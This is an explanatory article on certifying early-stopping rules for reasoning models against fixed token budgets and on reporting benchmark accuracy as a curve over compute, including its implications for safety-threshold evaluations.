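Savings from stopping rules such as OS-Pruner and BELT are usually measured against runs that the model finishes. By that measure, even a fixed token cap, which doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, can look useful. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of 80 problems and 6,000 on each of 20 harder ones, or 200,000 in total. A cap of 3,000 tokens doesn't affect the short runs and halves the long ones, which saves 30%. If the model gets most of the hard problems wrong anyway, or already has the answer halfway through, accuracy hardly changes. A trained stopping rule that also saves 30% at the same accuracy is no better than the cap.

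### What a rule has to beat

Stopping early rarely improves accuracy much, so its main benefit is saving tokens. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) replayed stopping rules on recorded runs of two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One rule, an oracle, used the answer key to stop each run at its best point. It used 39% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% on 110 problems and from 77.5% to 80.0% on 80, a gain of two correct answers in each case.

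Real stopping rules did worse. For the smaller model, none of 44 configurations, including fixed caps, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. A rule that stopped when provisional answers agreed saved 42% of tokens, but accuracy fell to 65.5%. Stopping early could add little accuracy because the model seldom abandoned right answers. The researchers restarted it four times from each of 379 points where it had a right answer, and for 348 of those points all four runs ended with a right answer.

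Stopping rules have had mixed results against simple baselines. The black-box method in *TRACES* (2026) only matched a token cap set in proportion to the average run length for each model and dataset, though it doesn't require the user to know that average. A trained probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) kept 98% of full accuracy on MATH-500 while saving 26% of tokens, whereas stopping at a fixed percentage of each run cut accuracy from 80% to 57%. But a fixed percentage is a weaker baseline than a token cap because it also shortens the short runs, and it can't be used in practice because the length of a run is unknown until it ends.

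### Counting the answers a rule loses

Dong and colleagues compared the compute used by a learned stopping rule, LearnStop, and a fixed budget, holding both to the same limit on lost answers. LearnStop makes the model give a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 tokens. A simple classifier uses eight features, including the length of the run, the model's confidence in the answer and its agreement with earlier ones, to estimate whether stopping is safe. The run stops when the estimate passes a threshold. The fixed budget stops every run at the same length and forces one answer.

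A question is lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but the rule returns a wrong answer. Let F be 1 if full reasoning gives a right answer and C be 1 if the rule does. The lost-correct risk is the share of all questions that the rule loses:

R = Pr(F = 1, C = 0)

Each method's accuracy includes the questions that both get right:

Pr(F = 1) = Pr(F = 1, C = 1) + R

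Pr(C = 1) = Pr(F = 1, C = 1) + Pr(F = 0, C = 1)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the loss of accuracy:

Pr(F = 1) − Pr(C = 1) = R − Pr(F = 0, C = 1) ≤ R

The last probability covers questions that the rule gets right because it stops the model before the model abandons the correct answer. If a rule loses four questions in 100 and gains one this way, accuracy falls by three points. A 5% limit on R therefore means accuracy can fall by at most five points. The limit is a share of all questions, so it lets a rule lose a larger share of a weaker model's right answers. Qwen3-8B answers 61% of GPQA-Diamond correctly, and a 5% limit lets a rule lose about one in twelve of those answers.

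The classifier's training labels follow the same definition: stopping is safe if the provisional answer is right or if full reasoning would end in a wrong answer anyway. On mathematics with the two Qwen3 models, a classifier trained only on whether the provisional answer was right saved 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points less, because it continued runs that would end in a wrong answer. But in three of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, it saved slightly or considerably more.

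### Certifying a rule on held-out questions

A rule that loses few questions in a sample may have been lucky. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible setting of a rule as a hypothesis to test on held-out labelled questions, called the calibration set. Dong and colleagues apply the method as follows, with a 5% limit on risk and 95% confidence:

1. Before looking at the calibration results, list the candidates from safest to riskiest. For fixed budgets this means from long to short, and for a learned rule from high thresholds to low ones.
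2. Count the questions k that the first candidate loses out of n. Calculate the probability that a candidate with a true risk of exactly 5% would lose k or fewer, p = Pr(Bin(n, 0.05) ≤ k).
3. If p is at most 0.05, certify the candidate and test the next one. Stop at the first failure.
4. Deploy the certified candidate with the lowest average cost, or let every run finish if none is cheaper than full reasoning.

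Testing dozens of candidates on the same questions would normally let some unsafe ones pass by luck. The fixed order limits this risk, because the evaluator can certify an unsafe candidate only if the first unsafe one in the list passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. Every certified candidate is therefore safe with 95% confidence, and choosing the one that uses the least compute doesn't weaken the guarantee. An evaluator who tests both fixed budgets and learned rules has two lists, and requires p to be at most 0.025 in each.

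The guarantee covers risk but not compute use. Choosing the candidate that uses the least compute tends to overstate its savings (the winner's curse), so the evaluator has to measure savings on other questions. Dong and colleagues used half of each benchmark for calibration and the other half for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

### Charging for provisional answers

Each check uses the tokens of the provisional answer. If the server has discarded its intermediate results, the model also has to reread the text for the check and again to resume the run. With p now standing for the price of a reread token relative to a generated one, a fixed budget of B tokens costs

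B + ℓ + p · (P + B)

where ℓ is the length of the forced answer and P the length of the prompt. A rule with many checks pays for every answer and every reread.

Full reasoning on the age problem took 1,065 tokens, including the answer. A rule that checks at 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens and then stops generates 796 tokens. Its checks and resumptions reread 3,328 tokens, ignoring the prompt. If a reread token costs a quarter as much as a generated one, roughly the price through an interface without caching, the rule costs as much as 1,628 generated tokens, which is more than letting the model finish. A fixed budget of 512 tokens also gives the right answer and costs as much as 645 generated tokens.

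The comparison also depends on the length of the forced answers. When the software stopped each answer at its first line break, LearnStop saved 45.7% on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B and the fixed budget saved 34.1%. When the researchers counted a flat 48 tokens per answer instead, LearnStop saved 23.8% and the fixed budget 33.1%.

### Results for 15 combinations

The experiment covered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics problems). The experiment tested 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Each cell shows the percentage of tokens saved by the fixed budget, then by LearnStop, with a 5% risk limit and free rereading.

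| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1 / 45.7 | 33.6 / 50.6 | 16.5 / 8.2 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 13.7 / 25.2 | 18.3 / 28.7 | 22.9 / 18.8 | 21.2 / 14.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 / 26.0 | 33.4 / 19.2 | 24.2 / 19.8 | 30.2 / 23.9 |
| AQuA | 18.7 / 29.1 | – | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0 / 11.0 | 4.7 / 19.2 | – | – |

The fixed budget saved 20.5% on average and LearnStop 22.7%, so nine tenths of LearnStop's average saving over full reasoning was available without any training. The difference between the two methods varied widely. With Qwen3-32B, LearnStop saved 17.0 points more than the fixed budget on GSM8K and 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro (calculated before rounding). The fixed budget did better in eight of the 15 combinations.

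On MMLU-Pro, the models got 18% to 41% of questions wrong even with full reasoning. Cutting those questions short can't lower accuracy, and they supplied 12 to 20 points of the fixed budget's saving. On mathematics, only 3% to 8% of the Qwen3 models' answers were wrong. GPQA-Diamond also has many wrong answers, but for one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models got right there, the answer settled only after 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed budget has to be long enough for these questions, while a learned rule can stop the other runs earlier.

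Rules based on one signal did worse. Dong and colleagues tested four such rules, which used confidence, entropy, jumps in confidence and repeated answers. When certified together, they saved less compute than the fixed budget in 13 of 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates confidence in a wrong answer needs a very cautious threshold to meet a 5% limit, so it stops few runs.

The better choice also depends on the user's requirements. It changed at least once in eight combinations as the risk limit rose from 5% to 20%. On mathematics with the Qwen3 models, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints lost its lead once the price of a reread token reached 2.6% to 7.9% of the price of a generated one. The price of rereading matters mainly to customers who pay per token. On the researchers' own server, response time closely followed the number of generated tokens even with the cache off. The fixed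 budget also shortened the slowest requests most. On MMLU-Pro, nine in ten requests finished within 48 seconds with the fixed budget, compared with 63 seconds with LearnStop and 139 with full reasoning.

Certifying both methods and deploying the one that used less compute saved 23.7% of compute on average. This worked worst on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where the chosen method fell 11.6 points short of the better one and there were only 99 calibration questions. Each question had only one recorded run. In one of two repeats with newly sampled runs for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, LearnStop went from 5.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead. Its 17-point lead on GSM8K stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points.

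### A threshold for giving up

LearnStop always returns an answer. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, February 2026) adds a second threshold for problems that the model is unlikely to solve. The run stops with an answer if the model's confidence passes an upper threshold, and stops without one if confidence falls below a lower threshold. The lower threshold rises as the run gets longer, so a longer run needs higher confidence to continue. The user sets limits on two kinds of error, whereas Davidov and colleagues' rule gave the fallback a value.

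A wrong early answer counts as an error of 1. If the model gives up, the error is the share of the current and remaining checks at which it would have had the right answer. For example, if it gives up at the sixth of ten checks and would have been right at two of the last five, the error is 0.4.

The researchers mixed AIME and GPQA problems in different proportions to see when giving up helps. When the model could solve three quarters of the problems, most of the reduction in token use came from the upper threshold. When it could solve half or a quarter, confidence never reached the upper threshold in many runs, and the lower threshold reduced token use at similar accuracy.

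The statistical test is much cruder than the one Dong and colleagues used. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured risk, where n is the number of validation questions and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With Wang and colleagues' 50 validation questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 17 points, so even a rule that made no errors could not be certified at a 10% limit. Certifying a 5% limit would take 600 questions without an error, compared with 59 under the binomial test. When Dong and colleagues used this kind of margin in their own procedure, LearnStop's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

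The guarantee also assumes that risk moves in only one direction as a threshold changes, which may not be true if a model abandons right answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method doesn't need this assumption. Giving up can also push the error rate over its limit when the limit is on the share of returned answers that are wrong. Suppose a rule returns 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If the lower threshold then removes 30 right answers and no wrong ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect it only under extreme changes in the questions.

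*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes another method, which needs no calibration questions. It treats evidence for stopping as the wealth of a gambler who bets that provisional answers are becoming more stable. The rule stops the run once the wealth reaches 1/α times the starting amount, or 20 times for α = 0.05. If stability has no upward trend, the probability of ever reaching that point is at most α, however often the software checks. In tests on 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rule beat cutting runs at a fixed fraction of the budget over most of the useful range. But a model can settle on a wrong answer, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often that happens.

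| Method | What the guarantee limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' procedure | Share of all questions lost by stopping early | Future questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions |
| Conformal Thinking | Wrong early answers, and giving up on solvable problems | The same mix, and risk that moves in one direction with each threshold |
| Lee, Han and Kim's rule | Chance of stopping when the stability signal has no upward trend | Nothing about other questions |

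None of these guarantees protects an individual answer. A lost answer looks like any other to the user.

### When the questions change

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on different questions by certifying them on one benchmark and using them unchanged on another with the same model. Across 44 pairs of benchmarks, the fixed budget and LearnStop each exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18, even though LearnStop responds to each run. Their worst risks were 50.8% and 45.0%, respectively.

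Most failures came from moving a rule to a task that needs longer reasoning. Moving rules for Qwen3-8B from GSM8K to MATH-500 lost 22.6% of questions with the fixed budget and 21.6% with LearnStop. Rules moved to a task with shorter reasoning were usually safe but wasteful. A budget moved this way saved 6.7% on average, while one calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

Recalibrating on half of the new task's questions brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs and restored the fixed budget's full saving. LearnStop kept its old classifier during this recalibration. Retraining the classifier raised LearnStop's average saving with the Qwen3 models from 23.1% to 28.2%.

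Wang and colleagues saw milder effects. Their limits held when they moved thresholds between AIME and GPQA, perhaps because their margins were wide. But moving from short problems to long ones caused trouble for the lower threshold, whose schedule depends on run length. Lee, Han and Kim moved Conformal Thinking's upper threshold from Qwen3-8B on AIME to other models and datasets, and found that it was often too cautious and wasted tokens.

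If the mix of questions changes in a known way, an evaluator can reweight the calibration set instead of collecting a new one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for this kind of reweighting, in which a calibration question counts for more if similar questions are more common in the new traffic. Large weights require more calibration questions, and reweighting can't help with kinds of questions missing from the calibration set.

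A service can't detect the problem from the answers it returns, because they don't show what the model would have answered if the run had continued. To detect it, the service has to let a sample of runs finish on questions with known answers.

### A test protocol

An evaluator can combine these methods into one test:

1. Split the labelled questions into separate sets for training the rule, calibrating it and measuring the result.
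2. Record full runs, with provisional answers at each checkpoint, and sample several runs per question if possible.
3. Compare the rule with full reasoning and with fixed budgets on a fine grid. When Dong and colleagues restricted fixed budgets to the 14 checkpoints, their average saving fell by 2.7 points, which made LearnStop look better than it was.
4. Charge for every provisional answer at its actual length, for rereading at the service's prices, and for any added network.
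5. Certify both methods at the same risk limit, then measure savings, lost answers and accuracy on the test questions.
6. Apply the chosen rule unchanged to a task with longer reasoning, and recalibrate if it exceeds the limit.

In this invented example, an evaluator has 200 calibration questions and a 5% risk limit. A candidate that loses four questions has p = 0.026, and one that loses five has p = 0.062. If the evaluator tests one list of candidates, p can be at most 0.05, so a candidate can lose up to four questions. Testing two lists lowers the limit on p to 0.025, so a candidate can lose only three.

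| Candidate | Questions lost | Average cost (tokens, with checks) | Certified alone | Certified when testing both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 6,000 | 1 | 2,700 | Yes | Yes |
| Cap of 4,000 | 3 | 2,280 | Yes | Yes |
| Cap of 3,000 | 5 | 1,980 | No | No |
| Learned rule, threshold 0.95 | 1 | 2,640 | Yes | Yes |
| Learned rule, threshold 0.90 | 3 | 2,340 | Yes | Yes |
| Learned rule, threshold 0.85 | 4 | 1,950 | Yes | No |

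The evaluator deploys the 4,000-token cap, which saves 24%, compared with 22% for the certified learned rule. The learned rule would have looked worthwhile if the evaluator had compared it only with full reasoning. If the evaluator had committed to the learned rule before seeing any results, the 0.85 threshold would have passed and saved 35%, but switching to that threshold after seeing the results would void the guarantee.

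More calibration questions would make such near misses less common. With 200 questions, a candidate whose true risk is 3% passes a 5% limit only 28% of the time, even when the evaluator tests it alone. With 1,000, it passes more than 90% of the time.

The evaluator then tries the 4,000-token cap on 200 questions from a harder task, and the cap loses 24 of them, or 12%. The old certificate doesn't apply to the harder task, so the evaluator has to repeat the calibration with questions from that task. Testing both lists requires at least 72 questions, because 0.95⁷² is the first power of 0.95 below 0.025. With fewer, even a candidate that loses no questions fails, and the service has to let every run finish.

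## Reporting accuracy as a function of compute

Evaluators usually publish one score per model, measured at one budget. That score can be accurate and still give the wrong ranking at other budgets. In this invented example, two models take the same benchmark with four different allowances:

| Tokens per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 40,000 | 54% | 50% |
| 160,000 | 58% | 60% |
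| 640,000 | 62% | 70% |

Model A gains two points of accuracy each time the token budget doubles and model B gains five, and their curves cross at about 100,000 tokens. A would lead by ten points on a leaderboard capped at 10,000 tokens, and B would lead by eight on one capped at 640,000.

The point where the two models' accuracy curves cross depends on token prices. If A's tokens cost $5 per million and B's cost $10, the models are equally accurate at $1.60 per problem, which buys 320,000 tokens from A or 160,000 from B. A is the better choice for a buyer who wants to spend less than that.

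Even for a single model, a score is hard to interpret without knowing what it cost to achieve. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, at an estimated $200 per task. With more compute, it scored 88% at about $20,000 per task, roughly 100 times the cost.

### Reducing a curve to one number

METR's July 2026 note compares the summaries that evaluators use. Here are several of them for models A and B, assuming that each run uses its whole allowance:

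| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 10,000 tokens | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy at 640,000 tokens | 62% | 70% |
| Cost of reaching 50% accuracy | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Cost of reaching 70% accuracy | Not reached | $6.40 |
| Gain per doubling | 2 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy net of cost, right answer worth $10 | 52% | 47% |
| Accuracy net of cost, right answer worth $50 | 57% | 59% |

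Papers usually report accuracy at a fixed compute budget, which is enough if every model's curve flattens well before that budget. If the curves are still rising, the choice of budget may determine which model ranks first. On an easy benchmark, a small budget can separate models that would all score close to 100% with more compute.

Another option is to raise the budget until accuracy levels off and report the score there, as METR did in its original work on time horizons. This score doesn't exist if the curve never levels off. Under the one-point rule of McFadyen and colleagues, neither model has levelled off, since A gains 6.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens and B gains 16.6.

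An evaluator using the rule can also mistake a temporary plateau for the final one. In the earlier example of 100 problems that need 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, accuracy is 70% at both 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. An evaluator who stopped there would miss the 20-point gain at 16,000.

The cost of reaching a fixed score is useful to a buyer who needs a certain accuracy, but it is undefined for a model that never reaches that score. The comparison between models also depends on the target: model A costs one-eighth as much as B at 50% accuracy and the same at 60%. A single ratio would be enough to compare a newer model with an older one only if the newer model needed the same fraction of the older one's tokens at every score. METR sees some reason to doubt this, because new models seem to reach scores that older ones couldn't have reached at almost any cost.

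The gain per doubling measures how well a model uses extra compute, but not how accurate it is. McFadyen and colleagues measured the two separately, using a rank correlation with release date that is 1 when every newer model ranks above every older one and 0 when release date makes no difference. On FrontierMath, newer models tended to have both higher accuracy at the token cap (0.87) and steeper curves (0.60). On Humanity's Last Exam, they tended to have higher accuracy (0.73), but their curves showed almost no tendency to be steeper (0.07).

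If accuracy follows a power law in compute, the natural measure of returns is elasticity, as used in economics, which is the percentage change in accuracy for each 1% change in compute. It can make weak models look better than they are. Doubling compute gives an elasticity of 1 if accuracy rises from 1% to 2%, but only 0.06 if it rises from 50% to 52%.

A point of accuracy can also matter more near the top of the scale. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%, and suggests plotting −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This counts the "nines" of reliability, so going from 90% to 99% is as large a step as going from 99% to 99.9%.

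### Accuracy net of cost

The last two rows of the table combine accuracy and cost. METR defines the expenditure-adjusted score as the score that would be equally good if it cost nothing. If s(x) is accuracy after spending x dollars and V is the value of a right answer, it is

ŝ = max over x of [ s(x) − x/V ]

When a right answer is worth $10, the best budget for model A is about 58,000 tokens, which cost $0.29 and give 55% accuracy. That cost is equivalent to 2.9 points of accuracy, and subtracting it gives an ŝ of 52%. The best budget for model B costs $0.72 and gives 54% accuracy, so its ŝ is 47%. When a right answer is worth $50, the best budget is larger for both models, and B has the higher ŝ.

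Each model gets the budget that suits it, so this is the fairest single number for a buyer whose V is known. It is a poor choice for a public leaderboard, because someone has to fix V for every reader. If the evaluator publishes the curve instead, each reader can use their own V.

### Comparing an agent with a person

METR also describes summaries that compare an AI agent's spending with a person's. In this invented example, both try to make a program faster:

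| Spending | AI agent's speed-up | Person's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 0.4% |
| $100 | 30% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| $2,000 | 43% | 80% |

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person, here $1,000. If the agent were better at every budget, there would be no such limit. If the two curves had similar slopes near the crossing, a small measurement error would shift the horizon a lot.

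The largest saving from using the agent is about $650, at a 30.4% speed-up that costs $109 with the agent and $759 with a person. The cost ratio is another option that still works when the agent is always better, but it depends heavily on the target. The agent is 50 times cheaper for a 20% speed-up and 7.5 times cheaper for 30%, while the costs are equal for 40%.

Time horizons are the same kind of measure, but they use only one point on the agent's curve. The evaluator gives the agent a fixed budget and checks whether it matches what a person achieved in a known time. METR cites the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, where the pass marks are scores a person reached after, for example, 8 or 40 hours. Reporting only whether the agent passed discards information. In the speed-up example, an evaluator who spent $100 on the agent could instead report that its result matched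 $750 of a person's work.

All of these comparisons need at least one point on a human curve, and testing people is expensive. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

### What researchers recommend

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability over a range of compute and, where possible, separate gains from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably and using fewer tokens. They also recommend that evaluators document and justify choices such as the number of submissions and whether the model is told when an answer is wrong. For tracking progress, they recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a large shared range.

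In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Noam Brown also proposed replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute. Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1, argued that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety. He proposed updating benchmarks and preparedness frameworks to reflect realistic use of large amounts of compute. In these frameworks, developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond.

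Concern about cost predates most reasoning models. METR's note quotes *AI Agents That Matter*, in which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues discuss AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. AlphaCode's accuracy was close to zero with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there is "seemingly no limit" to the compute that can raise accuracy. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone therefore rewards spending more on compute.

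METR adds that spending should include everything the work requires, such as tokens and any experiments an agent runs. Evaluators should also distinguish a fixed allowance per task from an average allowance that lets the system use more compute on harder tasks, because the two can give different accuracy even when the average is the same.

### What evaluators publish now

McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 benchmark papers, announcements, system cards and leaderboards in the spring of 2026. They found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit, 93% no cost cap and 56% no number of runs per task. Some of these gaps are harmless, since a test with a time limit may not need a token limit. But in reporting TerminalBench results, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 gave none of the limits the researchers looked for, while Anthropic's system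 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the time limit, the number of submissions and the number of runs.

The survey also shows that token budgets for the same benchmark can vary widely. The original FrontierMath paper allowed 10,000 tokens per problem. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, allowed 100,000 in several 2025 evaluations and 1 million by November of that year. If the increase from 100,000 to 1 million added as much as the increase from 1 million to 10 million did in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, it could raise a score by about 12 points. The original Humanity's Last Exam paper limited output to 8,192 tokens, while Moonshot AI allowed Kimi K2 Thinking 96,000 thinking tokens on that benchmark.

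The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, comes closer to publishing a curve. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots accuracy against cost per task and connects the points for each model's different reasoning levels. The leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices and explains why it omits any reasoning level.

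Under the same policy, ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so a reader can't tell how much of a difference between neighbouring reasoning levels is due to chance. It also caps spending at $10,000 per evaluation, which wouldn't have covered one task at the higher of o3's two costs. Retail prices also change, so a point can move along the cost axis even though the model is the same. Publishing token counts next to the costs would solve that problem.

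METR uses one large budget to measure time horizons for software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, with token and time limits. Afterwards, staff look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. METR publishes a single time horizon for each success rate, so readers can't see what a smaller budget would have given.

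Official guidance doesn't go as far as these researchers want. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It tells evaluators to publish the reasoning effort setting and the uncertainty with each result, and warns that the number of attempts affects the score. It doesn't require them to report accuracy as a curve over compute, and it describes returns to compute as more relevant to agents, which it leaves to other documents.

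The network built its guidance on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft has a separate part on analysing and reporting results.

Readers need to know at least the effort setting, but it doesn't replace a token count, because the same label can mean different amounts of thinking on different services.

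### Compute and safety thresholds

Many AI developers have safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. The inference budget matters more when testing for such a threshold than when comparing products, because a test that stops too early can wrongly place a model below the threshold.

Suppose a framework requires new safeguards when a model can complete eight-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. The best models have time horizons of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million, so they would fall below the threshold at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one. For one recent model, AISI found that the same increase in tokens raised the time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

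AISI argues that a score is a lower bound if accuracy is still rising with compute. An evaluator can use such a score to show that a model has crossed a threshold. To conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, the evaluator also needs evidence that more compute wouldn't help, or a reason to think that nobody could use more.

It is hard to put an upper limit on an attacker's budget with such an argument, because almost anyone could pay the $10 or so that AISI's 50-million-token cyber runs cost on average. AISI also points out that a capability too expensive today may become affordable as token prices fall. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to measure the low end of the curve as well, since it indicates what people with few resources could do.

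Repeated attempts raise the risk further. If an attack succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attacker can tell when it has worked, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, but real defenders might notice them and respond.

### Reasons to keep a small budget

Evaluations with large compute budgets are expensive, and AISI acknowledges that the most informative evaluations may be among the most expensive. METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure each time horizon, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

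Most of the compute needed to measure accuracy at several budgets goes to the largest one. Separate runs at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens use at most 31 million tokens per problem, less than twice the 16 million that the largest run needs alone. If the model doesn't know its limit, cutting off the largest run at each smaller budget takes even less compute than separate runs.

Comparability is the stronger reason for a small budget. AISI's trend in cyber time horizons uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI says understates what the models can do. It keeps the limit partly so that results are comparable over time and partly because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for their time horizons to be measured. If a model solves nearly every task, its success rate never falls to the 80% that marks the time horizon.

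The limit is already losing this advantage. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six. The 14-hour estimate at 50 million tokens is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it, so it probably relies on extrapolation. METR likewise warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Solving this problem requires longer tasks, though smaller budgets can postpone it.

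A small shared budget is reasonable for tracking a trend if the evaluator labels the result as the trend at that budget, because AISI found a steeper trend at 50 million tokens. A small budget isn't a good basis for deciding that a model is safe to release. An evaluator who records long runs can publish results for both small and large budgets.

### A checklist and a specimen

A reader needs the following information to interpret a curve or to repeat the measurement:

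- The exact model version, the provider, the prompt and any tools.
- How the evaluator varied the budget, and whether the model knew its limit.
- Tokens allowed and tokens used, with input, thinking and answer tokens listed separately.
- The number of attempts, how the system chose among the answers, and whether the model learned that an answer was wrong.
- The share of runs that hit the limit, returned nothing or gave an answer the marking program couldn't read, and how the evaluator scored them.
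- Intervals that treat repeated runs of one problem as related. NIST's AI 800-3 describes mixed-effects models as a more precise way to do this in many cases.
- The cost, including graders and experiments, with the prices and the date.
- Which problems the evaluator used to choose prompts and settings. The International Network calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes.
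- The largest budget tested, and the gain over the last doubling with its interval.

Here is a completed specimen for an invented model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 200 competition problems, four runs each, no tools |
| How the budget varied | Each run thought until it finished or reached 64,000 tokens. Software cut copies of the run at smaller budgets and forced an answer of at most 64 tokens. The model didn't know the limits. |
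| Failures | Unreadable answers counted as wrong: 3% at the smallest budget, 1% at the largest |
| Price | $10 per million output tokens, December 2026 |
| Tuning | The evaluator chose the wording of the forced answer on 40 other problems |
| Largest budget | 64,000 tokens, with 9% of runs still unfinished |
| Still rising there? | Yes, by 4 points over the last doubling (95% interval 1 to 7) |

| Tokens allowed | Average tokens used | Runs cut off | Accuracy (95% interval) | Gains / losses since last budget | Cost per attempt |
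|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,800 | 88% | 31% (26–36) | – | 3.8¢ |
| 8,000 | 7,000 | 70% | 44% (39–49) | 128 / 24 | 7.0¢ |
| 16,000 | 11,600 | 45% | 56% (51–61) | 120 / 24 | 11.6¢ |
| 32,000 | 16,800 | 22% | 64% (59–69) | 88 / 24 | 16.8¢ |
| 64,000 | 21,500 | 9% | 68% (63–73) | 48 / 16 | 21.5¢ |

The gains and losses are counts out of 800 attempts. The last doubling, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, corrected 48 wrong answers and made 16 right answers wrong, a net gain of 32, or four percentage points. The intervals for the two accuracies overlap, but the interval for their paired difference excludes zero.

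For a safety evaluator, the 68% is a lower bound on the model's best accuracy. A buyer can use the same rows to choose a budget. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens costs 4.7 cents more per attempt and adds four percentage points of accuracy, which is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than about $1.18. If the true gain is only one point, the low end of the interval, a right answer would have to be worth more than $4.70.
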